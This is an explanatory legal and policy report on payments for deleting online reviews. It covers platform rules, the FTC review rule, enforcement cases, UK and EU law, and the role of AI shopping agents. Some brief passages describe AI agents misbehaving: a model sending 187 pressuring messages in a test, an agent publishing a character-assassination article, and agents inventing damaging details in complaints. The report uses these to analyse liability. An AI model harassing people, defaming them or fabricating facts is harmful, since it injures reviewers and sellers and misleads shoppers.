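Hosts and guests on Airbnb still review each other, so each side has reason to fear a bad review from the other. Before 2014, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, the company published each review as soon as someone submitted it, so whoever wrote second could reward or punish the other side for its review. Airbnb then tried hiding both reviews until both sides had submitted theirs or until two weeks after checkout.

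Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, compared users under the two systems in a large randomized experiment. Sealing reviews led users to review more, retaliate less and give lower ratings. Holtz and Fradkin (2020) report in *Tit for Tat?* that sealing made guests 12 percent and hosts 17 percent more likely to write negative text, while guests gave 31 percent fewer one-star ratings. Honest complaints should have increased, so the drop in one-star ratings probably reflects less retaliation.

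The average guest rating fell by only 0.25 percent, or roughly a hundredth of a star. The change also didn't help drive bad hosts or guests off the platform, according to Fradkin and colleagues. Fear of retaliation was evidently only a small reason for Airbnb's high ratings. Sealing reviews also doesn't prevent refund-for-removal deals, which the two sides can make before either writes a review or after both reviews appear.

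In a second experiment, Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to half of the guests who had gone many days without reviewing their stay. The coupon raised the number of reviews by 70 percent and lowered the share of five-star reviews by eight percentage points, so the guests who had kept quiet were less satisfied than those who had posted. The coupon, which guests got whatever they wrote, brought out the kind of criticism that a payment for deletion removes.

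### What the platforms forbid

By the end of 2025, the large review platforms all barred either buyers or sellers from trading reviews for compensation, and most barred both. Airbnb's reviews policy, one of the broadest, barred people from providing or withholding a review in exchange for anything of value, such as a refund. Even a guest with a valid claim to a refund would break the policy by offering not to post a review in exchange for it.

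eBay's feedback extortion policy was narrower. It was aimed at buyers who threaten negative feedback to get something that the original listing did not include. On that wording, a demand for $200 over an $80 heater is clearly covered, while a demand for the $80 arguably isn't. Etsy, by contrast, counts a threat as extortion even when the refund is warranted. A consumer agent that works across several marketplaces could therefore send the same message and break the rules on one site but not on another.

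Amazon's community guidelines prohibited customers from creating, changing or posting reviews in exchange for compensation, including refunds. Sellers also could not offer refunds for changing or removing reviews. A similar ban had not stopped the seller of Katherine Scott's oil sprayer from making such an offer in 2021.

Google Maps, Yelp and Tripadvisor mostly cover businesses that sell to their customers off the platform. Google told businesses not to offer payment, discounts or free goods for posting a review or for revising or removing a negative one. Yelp objected to businesses even asking for reviews, and could put a public alert on a business's page if it offered incentives. Tripadvisor also banned incentives, and called it "blackmail" when a guest threatened a bad review unless the owner granted a refund or an upgrade. It asked owners to report such threats immediately, before the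 review arrived, so that its staff could connect the threat to the review.

A seller who reports a threat usually needs a written record of it. Marketplaces with their own messaging systems can look up the conversation, but a restaurant owner has to send Google or Tripadvisor a screenshot. Consumer agents now make phone calls, and a threat by phone may leave nothing to send. Proving a threat doesn't prove that the review is false. If a platform deletes a truthful review because its author used it as leverage, later shoppers lose the warning, just as they would have if the seller had paid to have it removed.

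Penalties for users range from losing a review to losing the account. Businesses can lose more. Google can stop a business from receiving new reviews for a time, hide its existing ones and warn visitors that it has removed fake reviews. Tripadvisor can lower a business in its rankings. Amazon and eBay can suspend a seller.

### Google's form for extorted businesses

In November 2025, Google warned about a scam in which criminals flood a business's Maps profile with fake one-star reviews, then contact the owner, often through a messaging app, and demand money to stop. Google advised owners not to pay and set up a form for them to report the demand and attach evidence.

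These scammers have never been customers, so their reviews are false and nobody owes them anything. The heater's buyer has a real complaint and a real claim, but a small business may not be able to tell the two apart at first. If several consumer agents send it similar messages in one week, each asking for a refund and mentioning a one-star review, the owner could reasonably mistake them for one of these campaigns. An order number and a photo of the broken heater would help the owner see the difference.

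### Can an agent post or delete a review?

Platforms want reviews to reflect the reviewer's first-hand experience. An agent has no such experience, so it can meet that standard only by passing on what the user says happened, such as being cold because a heater failed. It can't add details to make the complaint more persuasive.

Platforms differ on whether an agent may write the review. Amazon has said that it accepts reviews written with AI's help if they reflect a genuine experience, but its guidelines also prohibited posting on someone else's behalf. Yelp expects reviewers to write their own text, and Tripadvisor has removed reviews that it believed AI had generated. An agent that drafts a review for the user to check and post is therefore less likely to break Amazon's rules than one that posts by itself, but even drafting conflicts with what Yelp expects.

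A platform may also prohibit the agent from using the site at all. In February 2026, eBay updated its user agreement to prohibit AI-driven bots that access the site without its permission. Amazon has its own restrictions. The same issue arises whether the agent is posting a review or deleting one, because a site that lets reviewers remove their reviews doesn't necessarily let them use software to do it. Users can avoid this problem by deleting the review by hand, but the ban on doing so for money still applies.

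### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

The main legal test of such restrictions is about shopping. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. The two companies' dispute became public in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). In March 2026, Amazon won a court order that kept the assistant out of its customers' accounts.

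The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out that order on August 4. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the judges held that the assistant is a tool and that its user is the one who accesses Amazon. Comet runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never connect to Amazon. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

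The court also said that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

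Amazon changed its approach on September 21, when it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The Ninth Circuit had left Amazon free to set rules through its terms of service, so the case now depends more on what customers and Perplexity agreed to than on who accessed which computer. The lawsuit is back in the district court and remains unresolved.

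The August ruling offers limited protection to someone who wants an agent to post a review. It makes a hacking claim against the maker of a browser assistant much harder to win, at least in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers. But the judges were considering software on the user's own machine, and a court might rule differently on an agent such as OpenAI's Dot, which works from its own computer in the cloud. The user has also accepted Amazon's terms, so Amazon can object to the agent even if no one has broken a computer crime law.

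Amazon can also shut an agent out. It began blocking Meta's Muse the day before it filed the new complaint, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon got a message saying that an unauthorized AI agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Muse can still help those customers write a complaint about a heater, but they have to log in and post the review themselves.

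## What do review laws forbid, and whom do they bind?

Review laws apply even to people who haven't agreed to them, unlike a platform's terms, but most of these laws target businesses. In the United States, most refund-for-removal deals fall outside the FTC review rule, so their legality under federal review law depends mainly on the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act.

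### Payments for writing a review

Section 465.4 of the rule prohibits a business from giving people money or other incentives to write reviews that express a particular sentiment, positive or negative. The heater's seller would break it by paying customers $20 for five-star reviews, as would a rival that paid for one-star reviews. The rule allows a reward, such as Airbnb's $25 coupon, for any honest review, good or bad.

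The condition that a review be positive can be implied. FTC staff give the example of a restaurant that offers a $5 coupon with the words "Tell us how much you loved your visit". A diner could reasonably conclude that only praise earns the coupon. The FTC had already brought a case of this kind in 2015 against AmeriFreight, which offered past customers a chance at a monthly $100 prize for the review with the "most captivating subject line and best content" but never said that the reviews had to be positive.

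Three commenters (an individual, a retailer and a trade association) told the FTC that disclosing payment for a review should be enough. In the notice that accompanied the rule, the FTC answered that such a disclosure doesn't reveal that the review had to be positive, and that shoppers who look only at the average rating never see it. Disclosure would help even less after a removal deal, because the review that could have carried it is gone.

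Section 465.4 doesn't cover a buyer who threatens to post a bad review, because it applies to businesses that provide incentives for writing reviews. The buyer is demanding an incentive, and a seller who gives in is paying for a review not to be written. FTC staff say that even a consumer who accepts money for a five-star review doesn't violate the section.

Edited reviews are harder to classify. Suppose a seller pays a buyer $80 to change a one-star rating to five stars. According to the staff answers, the rule doesn't prohibit paying a consumer to change a review. But the rule counts a rating without text as a review, so the seller has arguably paid for a new review with a required sentiment. The staff answers aren't binding and offer no protection from liability. A seller who specifies five stars therefore runs a greater risk under the rule than one who pays for deletion.

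### Threats against reviewers

Section 465.7(a) applies to "anyone", including ordinary consumers. It prohibits certain kinds of pressure when someone uses them to prevent a review or get one removed:

- *A groundless legal threat* rests on a legal claim that existing law doesn't support, or on facts for which there is no evidence and probably never will be. The heater's seller can't threaten to sue over a review that it knows is accurate. It can threaten a lawsuit over an invented fire.
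- *A physical threat* needs little explanation.
- *Intimidation* means forcing someone into an action, or deterring them from it, by making them afraid. The FTC lists abusive messages, stalking, character assassination and sexual harassment as possible examples.
- *A public false accusation* counts if the accuser makes it in response to a review and either knows that it is false or recklessly disregards whether it is true. The FTC added the words about knowledge and recklessness after trade associations worried about honest mistakes.

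A buyer who writes "refund me or I'll post one star" is threatening to publish a review, so section 465.7(a) doesn't apply. It wouldn't apply even if the buyer planned to falsely report a fire in the review, although the threat might then be extortion. Because the section covers "anyone", it could apply in a less likely case, such as a user's agent harassing another customer until they deleted a five-star review.

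Sellers can still contact unhappy customers. The FTC doesn't consider it intimidation to offer help, or simply to ask a satisfied customer to update a review. It is less clear when repeated contact becomes intimidation. The company that emailed Katherine Scott about her oil sprayer warned that the emails would continue until she replied, which sounds more annoying than frightening. It would be easier to describe a seller's agent as abusive if it sent a reviewer 187 messages, the number Grok 4.7 sent over a train fare in the Vals AI test. The FTC would still have to show that the messages worked by frightening the reviewer.

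Public attacks by agents would be a more serious problem. If a seller's agent tried to get a heater review removed by publishing an article like the one about the matplotlib maintainer, the article could amount to character assassination. It could also be a public false accusation if the agent made up facts. A language model has no state of mind that a court is used to judging, so the FTC would probably look at the seller's. A seller that let the agent publish accusations without checking them might well have been reckless.

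### Payments for deleting a review

In 2023, when the FTC invited comments on its draft rule, Yelp and an individual recommended extending section 465.4 to payments for removing or changing reviews. The FTC replied that paying consumers to change or remove truthful negative reviews "may be" unfair or deceptive, but that the practice was "beyond the scope of this rulemaking". It gave the same answer about a seller who will resolve a complaint only if the customer changes or removes a truthful negative review.

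The FTC gave no further reason in either passage. Elsewhere in the notice, it said it had limited the rulemaking to clearly unfair or deceptive practices that it had evidence were prevalent. The law requires evidence of prevalence for this kind of rule, and such evidence is hard to collect for removal deals because the reviews are gone. The FTC can't interpret the existing rule to cover these deals. Banning them by name would take another rulemaking, and the last one took almost two years from the first notice in November 2022 until the rule took effect.

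In both passages the FTC pointed to its Endorsement Guides, which explain how it applies Section 5 to reviews and endorsements. Paragraph 255.2(d) advises advertisers not to procure or suppress reviews in any way that has "the effect of distorting or otherwise misrepresenting what consumers think of their products". The wording concerns effects, so a seller can't rely on having meant the payment as a kindness. The Guides aren't law, so to win a case the FTC would have to prove that the practice was unfair or deceptive under Section 5.

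A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In the earlier heater example, 24 deals led some shoppers to buy the worse product, and those shoppers had no practical way to avoid the harm because they couldn't know about the deleted reviews. The $80 refunds to 24 people exceeded the misled shoppers' losses on some assumptions, but they don't justify the deletions because the seller could have paid the same refunds and left the reviews up.

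A federal court accepted part of this reasoning in *FTC v. Roca Labs*, a case about a weight-loss company that used contract clauses and legal threats against critical customers. The court found that substantial injury was likely, in a passage quoted by Goldman (2018) in *Roca Labs' Anti-Review Clause Violates FTC Act*. It relied on an expert's evidence that missing criticism could make people more inclined to buy. Paying for silence is less coercive than threatening to sue, but later shoppers lose the same information.

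Deception fits less well when a marketplace displays the reviews. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A seller that presents reviews on its own website as its customers' opinions could well mislead people by paying to have bad ones removed. On Amazon, the marketplace calculates and displays the average rating. A seller that pays for removals still distorts that average, but the FTC may find it easier to call the practice unfair than to identify a misleading statement by the seller.

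The timing and wording of a refund offer therefore matter. The second email to Scott offered $20 for deletion, the kind of payment the FTC warned about. The first email put no condition on the refund, but it might still have been a problem if the rest of the conversation implied one, since courts consider the overall impression a message leaves.

The warning also covers only *truthful* negative reviews. A seller who pays to remove a review about an invented heater fire isn't distorting what customers think of the heater. Other reviews contain honest mistakes, such as the one from the buyer who may have mistaken a manufacturing date for an expiry date. Removing the mistaken claim would help other shoppers, but paying to remove the whole review might also remove an accurate complaint about something else.

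### What the difference means for penalties

A court can impose a civil penalty on a business that knowingly violates the rule, even for a first violation. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for letters to suspected violators, gives the maximum as $53,088 per violation. The FTC must show that the business actually knew its conduct was unfair or deceptive and prohibited by the rule, or that the circumstances fairly implied such knowledge.

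Section 5 has no civil penalty for most first violations. The FTC can order a business to stop and can seek penalties if it later breaks the order. Recovering money for consumers has also been harder since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that the agency could not do so through the type of lawsuit it had relied on for decades. The FTC now usually has to bring an administrative case first, then prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

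In 2017 the FTC had to use Section 5 to act against trampoline sellers that ran review sites and claimed the sites were independent. According to a footnote in the warning letter, the rule now covers the same conduct, and violators would face civil penalties.

For the heater's seller, the consequences vary as follows:

| Conduct | Does the rule prohibit it? | Could it violate Section 5? |
|---|---|---|
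| The seller pays $20 for a five-star review | Yes, section 465.4 | Yes |
| The seller threatens a groundless lawsuit over an honest review | Yes, section 465.7(a) | Yes |
| The seller pays $80 for the deletion of an honest review | No | Yes |
| The seller refunds $80, then asks for an update without a condition | No | Unlikely |
| The buyer threatens an honest review unless the seller refunds $80 | No | Unlikely |

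If the seller bought 24 five-star reviews and a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $1.27 million. If it bought 24 deletions instead, it would face no civil penalty in a first case. Deletions could also raise the average rating more. In the earlier example, removing 24 one-star reviews raised the average from 3.4 to 4.5, while adding 24 five-star reviews would raise it to 3.8. A seller that considered only federal penalties would have good reason to prefer deletion.

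Neither a shopper who bought the wrong heater nor the maker of the better one could sue under the rule, because it gives other people no right to do so. They might have claims under state consumer law or federal false-advertising law, but they would first have to discover that the reviews had existed.

### Users, sellers and sellers' agents

The rule poses little risk to an ordinary user. FTC staff say consumers can't be liable under it for what they say or leave out of a review, even if they lie, though defamation and extortion law can still apply. Section 5 covers "persons" as well as companies, but the FTC's warnings about removal concern those who pay for it. The FTC would have a better argument for treating someone as a business if they repeatedly bought products in order to be paid for withholding or removing bad reviews.

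The seller takes most of the legal risk, even if the buyer proposed the deal. Suppose a consumer agent writes, "Refund the $80 and we will delete the review." The user would probably not violate federal review law by accepting the money, but the seller might violate Section 5 by paying it on that condition. It is safer for the seller to decide whether the refund is due, pay it if it is, and tell the user that the review may stay up. This also helps an honest buyer, whose claim to the $80 never depended on the review.

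If the seller's own AI agent proposes the deal, the seller can't shift the blame to the software, because neither the rule nor Section 5 treats an AI agent as a separate legal person. The nearest comparison in the FTC notice is a rogue employee who buys fake reviews without the employer's knowledge. The FTC wrote that a business may not know what every employee is doing but should pay attention to red flags. An agent's messages are easier to search than an employee's private conversations, and a log full of offers to pay for five-star reviews would be an obvious red flag. To obtain penalties, the FTC would still have to prove the higher level of knowledge that the statute requires.

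That discussion concerned fake reviews, which a section of the rule covers. An agent that only offered refunds for deleting reviews would raise the same question under Section 5, but ignorance would be a weaker defense for the seller there, because the FTC doesn't have to prove intent to show that a practice was unfair or deceptive. A seller that gave an agent a refund budget and told it to improve the average rating could be responsible for the deals that followed, even if nobody had told the agent to make them.

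The company that supplies a seller's agent could also be liable. FTC staff note that advertising agencies, review brokers and reputation management companies are not immune under the rule. Such a company could violate section 465.4 if it paid customers for positive reviews, or section 465.7(a) if it intimidated them into deleting negative ones. If it only automated payments for deletion, it would not violate the rule but could still violate Section 5.

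### Could a consumer agent's maker be liable?

Meta, OpenAI and other companies that sell consumer agents count as businesses under the rule. Section 465.2(a) prohibits a business from writing, creating or selling a review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what they experienced. If an agent posts a review describing a heater fire that never happened, the company's software has produced a false review, but it is unclear whether the company itself has written or sold it.

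The answer may depend on where the falsehood came from. If the user dictates that the heater failed after a week, the agent fixes the grammar, and the user posts the result, the company has helped someone describe their own experience, and nothing in the review is false. If the user says only "it broke" and the agent adds smoke, a burned carpet and a frightened child, those details came from the company's product, and the user may not have noticed them. If the user lied to the agent about a fire, the company is in a better position than in the second case, since it had no easy way to check.

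Section 465.2(a) does not require that the business knew the review was false, whereas the paragraphs on buying reviews and getting them from insiders include the words "knew or should have known." On a literal reading, a company could therefore violate the rule by unknowingly writing a false review, although it would face civil penalties only if it had the knowledge described above. A company could respond that the user is the author and the agent is a writing tool. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument about Perplexity's shopping assistant, but it was interpreting computer crime law, so a court could decide differently about who writes a review.

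Opinions carry less legal risk than factual claims. FTC staff explain that section 465.2 covers misrepresentations of what happened to the reviewer, but not of the reviewer's opinion. An agent that writes "the worst heater I have ever owned" for a mildly annoyed user is exaggerating an opinion, whereas adding "it burned my hand" when it didn't would misrepresent the user's experience. An agent has more opportunities to add false details like this when it tries harder to make a complaint persuasive.

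The FTC tested a broader theory against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating reviews and testimonials. Its September 2024 complaint alleged that a user could enter a few words and get a detailed review containing claims the user never supplied. A request about dog shampoo, for example, could return praise for a shinier coat and less shedding. Some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews. The FTC argued that Rytr had given others the means to deceive consumers and that the service was itself unfair. Rytr settled without paying money, and the order barred it from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose.

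Two of the FTC's five commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, dissented. They objected that people could use the tool to draft honest reviews and that the complaint didn't show that anyone had posted the generated ones. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That December the FTC reopened the case and set the order aside, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It concluded that the complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

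The reversal makes the current FTC less likely to pursue a company merely because its product can write false reviews. It didn't change the review rule, which the agency was enforcing at the same time. The dissenters' objection also applies less strongly to a consumer agent than to Rytr's tool, because the agent can post the review itself and leave a record of doing so. A company that advertised "guaranteed refunds through one-star threats", or that trained its agent to embellish complaints, would face far greater legal risk than one whose general-purpose agent sometimes made a mistake.

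A consumer agent's maker can get into trouble with the FTC for making untested claims about its product, as well as for embellishing complaints. DoNotPay advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" and offered to help people with tasks like writing legal documents and disputing bills. The FTC alleged that it had never tested whether its output matched the work of a human lawyer. An order that became final in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

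The case wasn't about reviews, but its reasoning applies to companies that promise refunds. Section 5 requires a reasonable basis for objective advertising claims, such as a success rate in negotiations. It could also apply if a company told users that its agent could distinguish legal threats from illegal ones but had never tested whether it could. In a review dispute, a confident mistake about extortion could have much worse consequences for the user than a failed refund request.

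### Enforcement so far

The FTC took its first step in enforcing the rule on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies (Crowell & Moring, *Keeping it Real*, 2025). In its template letter, the FTC told recipients to stop any prohibited conduct immediately and to reply within five business days with the actions they planned. The sample allegation was that a business had paid employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and family. The template's summary of the rule's prohibitions does not include paying for a review's removal. According to DLA Piper (2025), the letters indicated that the agency would look for review violations directly instead of acting only on those it found in other investigations.

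The clearest case about refunds for deleting reviews was already under way and didn't depend on the rule. In July 2025 the FTC took action against NextMed, a telehealth company that sold weight-loss programs based on drugs such as Wegovy and Ozempic. The FTC alleged that NextMed had given customers refunds or gift cards in exchange for changing or removing negative reviews. Alston & Bird (2025) describes the allegation more strongly, saying that NextMed approved refunds on the condition that customers removed their reviews, which is almost exactly the offer of $80 for deleting the heater review.

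The FTC described NextMed's conduct as "unfairly distorting consumer reviews", which combines language from Section 5 and paragraph 255.2(d). NextMed and its two founders agreed to pay $150,000, and the order became final in December 2025. The settlement also covered hidden membership terms, fake testimonials, slow refunds and other allegations, so the payment wasn't for refund-for-removal deals alone. The case shows that the FTC is willing to treat these deals as a violation, but no judge decided whether they were unfair, so a seller that fought such a case could still win.

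In May 2026, the Justice Department and the Illinois attorney general sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it posed as a local repair business but employed no technicians. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, reports that the company allegedly created fake listings, posted five-star ratings through employees and relatives, and bought more fake reviews. The complaint sought civil penalties under the rule. Inside Privacy lists no claim about refunds in exchange for deleting reviews. The blog also mentions a recent settlement under the rule with TruHeight, which sold supplements meant to make children and teenagers taller.

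In October 2026, the FTC sued Digital Forensics Corporation. The company charged people between $1,499 and $20,000 to help them deal with sextortion, in which criminals threaten to share someone's sexual images. The FTC alleges that the company refused partial refunds to customers unless they removed negative reviews, and that it paid Uber drivers to post fabricated testimonials with staged photos (Smalley, 2026, *FTC: Company netted at least $60 million charging sextortion victims*). A federal court temporarily halted the company's activities (FTC, 2026) but has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

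Smalley notes that many of the customers had cited a refund policy in their contracts. If the company owed them refunds, it was withholding money that was already theirs until they agreed to keep quiet. The fabricated testimonials fall under the rule's ban on false reviews, at least if they were posted after October 2024. The rule doesn't cover the refund condition by itself, so that condition falls under Section 5. The lawsuit could give a court its first good opportunity to decide whether such a condition is unfair, but the judge may not need to if the FTC proves that the company sold investigations it never carried out.

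In November 2026 the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle allegations that it had misled shoppers about delivery times, product reviews and the origin of its cotton. The money will go to affected consumers and, as with NextMed, the payment covers several kinds of alleged misconduct. The order prohibits Shein from suppressing negative reviews. *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) mentions no refunds tied to reviews. Shein said the agreement was not an admission of liability.

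In the two known cases involving refunds for deletion, NextMed and Digital Forensics, the companies were also accused of much more. The FTC has limited staff and can't see most private settlements, so it is unlikely to notice an otherwise honest heater seller that occasionally pays for a review to be deleted. Consumer agents could change that by leaving users with thousands of written offers they can forward to the FTC.

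### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The consumer provisions of the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, in force since April 2025, ban fake reviews and reviews that conceal an incentive. A trader can't submit such a review or commission someone else to write one. If a seller paid the heater's buyer $80 to change a one-star review to five stars, and the edited review didn't mention the payment, the seller would probably violate the ban on hidden incentives. In the US, it is unsettled whether the edited review in such a deal counts as a new one.

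The Act also bans publishing reviews in a misleading way, for example by removing negative ones while leaving positive ones up. This ban applies more clearly to a seller that deletes criticism from its own website than to one that pays a buyer to delete a review from Amazon, because Amazon is the publisher. Paying for the deletion could still violate the Act's general bans on misleading or unprofessional practices if the review's absence was likely to affect what ordinary consumers bought.

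Publishers must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep banned reviews off their sites. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK regulator, says in its guidance that it expects them to have clear policies, assess their risks, investigate suspicious reviews and act on what they find. The FTC rule, by contrast, doesn't require a business that merely hosts reviews to investigate them. The CMA can fine a business up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without first going to court, even for a first violation.

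EU law bans submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews, and "misrepresenting consumer reviews" to promote products. A 2019 law added these bans to the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and member countries had to apply them from May 2022. The 2019 law's preamble gives publishing positive reviews while deleting negative ones as an example of manipulation. The ban arguably also covers sellers that pay buyers to delete negative reviews, since the result is the same, but national authorities and courts would have to decide. For violations that affect consumers in several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4 percent of the trader's turnover in those countries.

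Both systems apply to *traders*, a term that includes people who act on a trader's behalf, so a company running a seller's refund agent could be responsible along with the seller. The heater's buyer is a consumer, so, as in the US, the review bans don't prohibit the buyer from threatening to post an honest review. Shoppers misled by the remaining reviews have more legal protection in Europe. EU countries must give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction, and UK law allows some similar claims. To use these remedies, though, a shopper would still need to find out that a seller had paid to have the missing review deleted.

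## Can a refund agreement bind a customer to silence?

A seller that pays to have a review removed usually wants the customer to promise not to repost it. In the United States, that promise is void if it is part of the standard terms of the sale. It is probably valid if the buyer and seller negotiated it individually after a dispute. The hardest case is a standard release that every customer must sign to get a refund.

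Congress acted after cases like that of KlearGear, an online retailer. Years after a Utah couple criticized the company in a review, it demanded a $3,500 "disparagement fee" under its standard terms. The couple disputed that the terms contained such a clause. *Online Reviewers Get New Protections* (Cohen, 2017) describes how KlearGear sent the supposed debt to collectors, which damaged the couple's credit. The couple sued and won by default. *Confidentiality Clauses in Settlement Agreements After the Consumer Review Fairness Act* (Barnes, 2023) puts the original purchase at $20 and the judgment at $306,750.

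Other customers did less well. In a 2015 case that Barnes cites, a federal court dismissed most of a landlord's claims against vacation renters who had complained online, but let him sue for breach of a clause banning such complaints. Another owner charged Tom and Terri Dorow's credit card $500 for an unfavorable review, then refunded the money when they agreed to remove it.

### What the Act makes void

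President Obama signed the *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016* (CRFA) into law in December 2016. The Act protects a *covered communication*, which is a review or similar assessment of a business's goods, services or conduct by an individual who has a form contract with that business. The review can be written, spoken or pictorial, so a video of a broken heater counts.

A *form contract* is a contract with standardized terms that a business uses "in the course of selling or leasing" its goods or services, and that the customer has no meaningful opportunity to negotiate. The terms a buyer accepts by clicking a button at checkout fit this definition. Contracts with employees and independent contractors don't count.

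A term in a form contract is void if it prohibits or restricts reviews, makes the customer pay for posting one, or transfers the copyright in a review. Some companies had claimed to own their customers' reviews to make websites take them down. A seller may still ask for a non-exclusive license to use a review.

The Act also prohibits a business from offering a form contract with a void term, whether or not it enforces the term. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Charges Companies For Prohibiting Negative Consumer Reviews* describes a vacation rental company whose contract required renters to pay $250,000 if they left a review of less than five stars. The FTC could challenge that contract without waiting for the company to collect.

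Under the exceptions, a standard term can forbid reviews that are clearly false or misleading, abusive, or unrelated to the product, and it can protect trade secrets and private medical files. A seller can also still sue for defamation if a reviewer makes up a fire. None of this allows the seller to forbid an accurate report that a heater stopped working within a week.

The FTC, state attorneys general and other state consumer officials can enforce the Act. A violation counts as breaking an FTC trade rule, so a business that knowingly commits one can face civil penalties the first time. A seller that pays for a deletion therefore risks much more if it uses a form contract, because a first violation of Section 5 alone usually carries no such penalty. Customers can't sue under the Act, as Barnes notes, but a customer sued by a seller can argue that the clause is void. Customers can also still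 bring any claims that state law provides.

### Silence in exchange for a discount

The FTC challenged silence clauses under Section 5 before the CRFA took effect. In its 2015 complaint against the weight-loss company Roca Labs, quoted by Boing Boing (2015), the FTC called it unfair to bind buyers to terms that prohibited truthful negative reviews. The company said its customers had accepted the clause in return for a lower price. According to *FTC v. Roca Labs, Inc* (2018), a law professor's summary of the ruling, customers who broke the clause supposedly owed the full price of $1,580, or $100,000 under some versions.

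The court ruled for the FTC in September 2018. It found that Roca Labs had falsely claimed that customers had agreed to silence in exchange for a substantial discount, the FTC reported. Techdirt's *Years Later, FTC Wins Case Against Roca Labs* quotes the court's finding that the company's threats had prevented some customers from getting refunds. The judgment was $25 million, Advertising Law Updates reported in *Suppressing Customer Reviews Leads to $25 Million Judgment*, but the case also covered unsupported weight-loss claims and other deception.

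The ruling left some doubt about discounts that customers had really agreed to. The CRFA removes most of that doubt for standard sales terms, because it has no exception for customers who got something in return. If the checkout page offered $10 off to buyers who promised never to review the heater, the promise would still be void.

### The standard refund release

Suppose the heater's seller agrees to refund the $80 and sends a link to a one-page release. By accepting it, the buyer gives up any further claim over the heater and promises not to post about it. Every customer who wants a refund must accept the same release, and the seller won't change the wording.

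Barnes argues that the CRFA doesn't apply to settlements. He concedes that a settlement may have standardized terms that the customer has little room to negotiate, so his argument depends on the phrase "in the course of selling", which he takes to mean at the time of the sale. When the parties settle, the sale is over, the seller is paying the buyer, and the contract is meant to end a dispute. Barnes also thinks excluding settlements is good policy, because they save both sides the cost and uncertainty of a lawsuit, and a seller may be more willing to settle if the complaint stays private.

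In Barnes's main example, hotel cleaning staff damage the belongings of a guest named Bill. Bill complains, threatens legal action, and negotiates a payment and a confidentiality clause with a senior manager. It makes sense to treat that agreement differently from the terms Bill clicked through when he booked. But the buyer of the heater has only clicked through another page. Barnes distinguishes formal settlements from the quick returns and refunds that resolve many complaints.

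There is also a reasonable argument that a refund form is part of selling. Stores advertise money-back guarantees to attract buyers, so a form that buyers must sign to use the guarantee arguably belongs to the sale. If the Act covered only the moment of purchase, a seller could move its ban on reviews from the checkout page to the refund page. The ban would then apply mainly to unhappy customers, whose reviews the seller most wants to stop. This argument is weaker for a payment the seller never promised, such as a goodwill refund long after the return period.

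The FTC took the broader view of the Act in 2020, when it sued Online Trading Academy (OTA), which sold investment courses for up to tens of thousands of dollars. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) alleged that OTA often gave refunds only if customers signed a form contract with a non-disparagement clause. Some versions prohibited negative comments to "any person or entity", including on social media. The complaint described these as form contracts offered "in the course of selling", although customers signed them when seeking refunds.

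In a brief filed the same day, the FTC (2020) said that OTA would not negotiate the silence clause. The company often resisted refunds after a three-day cancellation period but sometimes paid customers who threatened a lawsuit or bad publicity. Its chief operating officer told the FTC that the company didn't need the "reputation risk". Customers who got a refund by threatening to speak out therefore had to promise to stay silent.

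The *Preliminary Injunction* (2020), issued in April by the US District Court for the Central District of California, found that OTA had used "standardized refund agreements" to inhibit negative reviews and that the FTC would probably win its CRFA claim. The findings don't explain why a refund agreement counts as a contract used in the course of selling. The ruling was also provisional, and OTA later settled. The FTC announced that the company's founder and others would pay millions of dollars toward refunds and that OTA would forgive thousands of customers' debts. The injunction is good evidence of how a court might treat the heater release, but not a binding answer.

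### The SmileDirectClub order

The District of Columbia avoided the question by using its own consumer protection law against SmileDirectClub, which sold teeth aligners by mail. The District's Office of the Attorney General alleged in *AG Racine Sues SmileDirectClub for Making Consumers Sign Confidentiality Agreements* that customers who wanted a refund after 30 days had to sign a release that required them to delete negative reviews and threatened fines of $10,000 per violation. The company allegedly required this release even from customers whose injuries had needed medical treatment.

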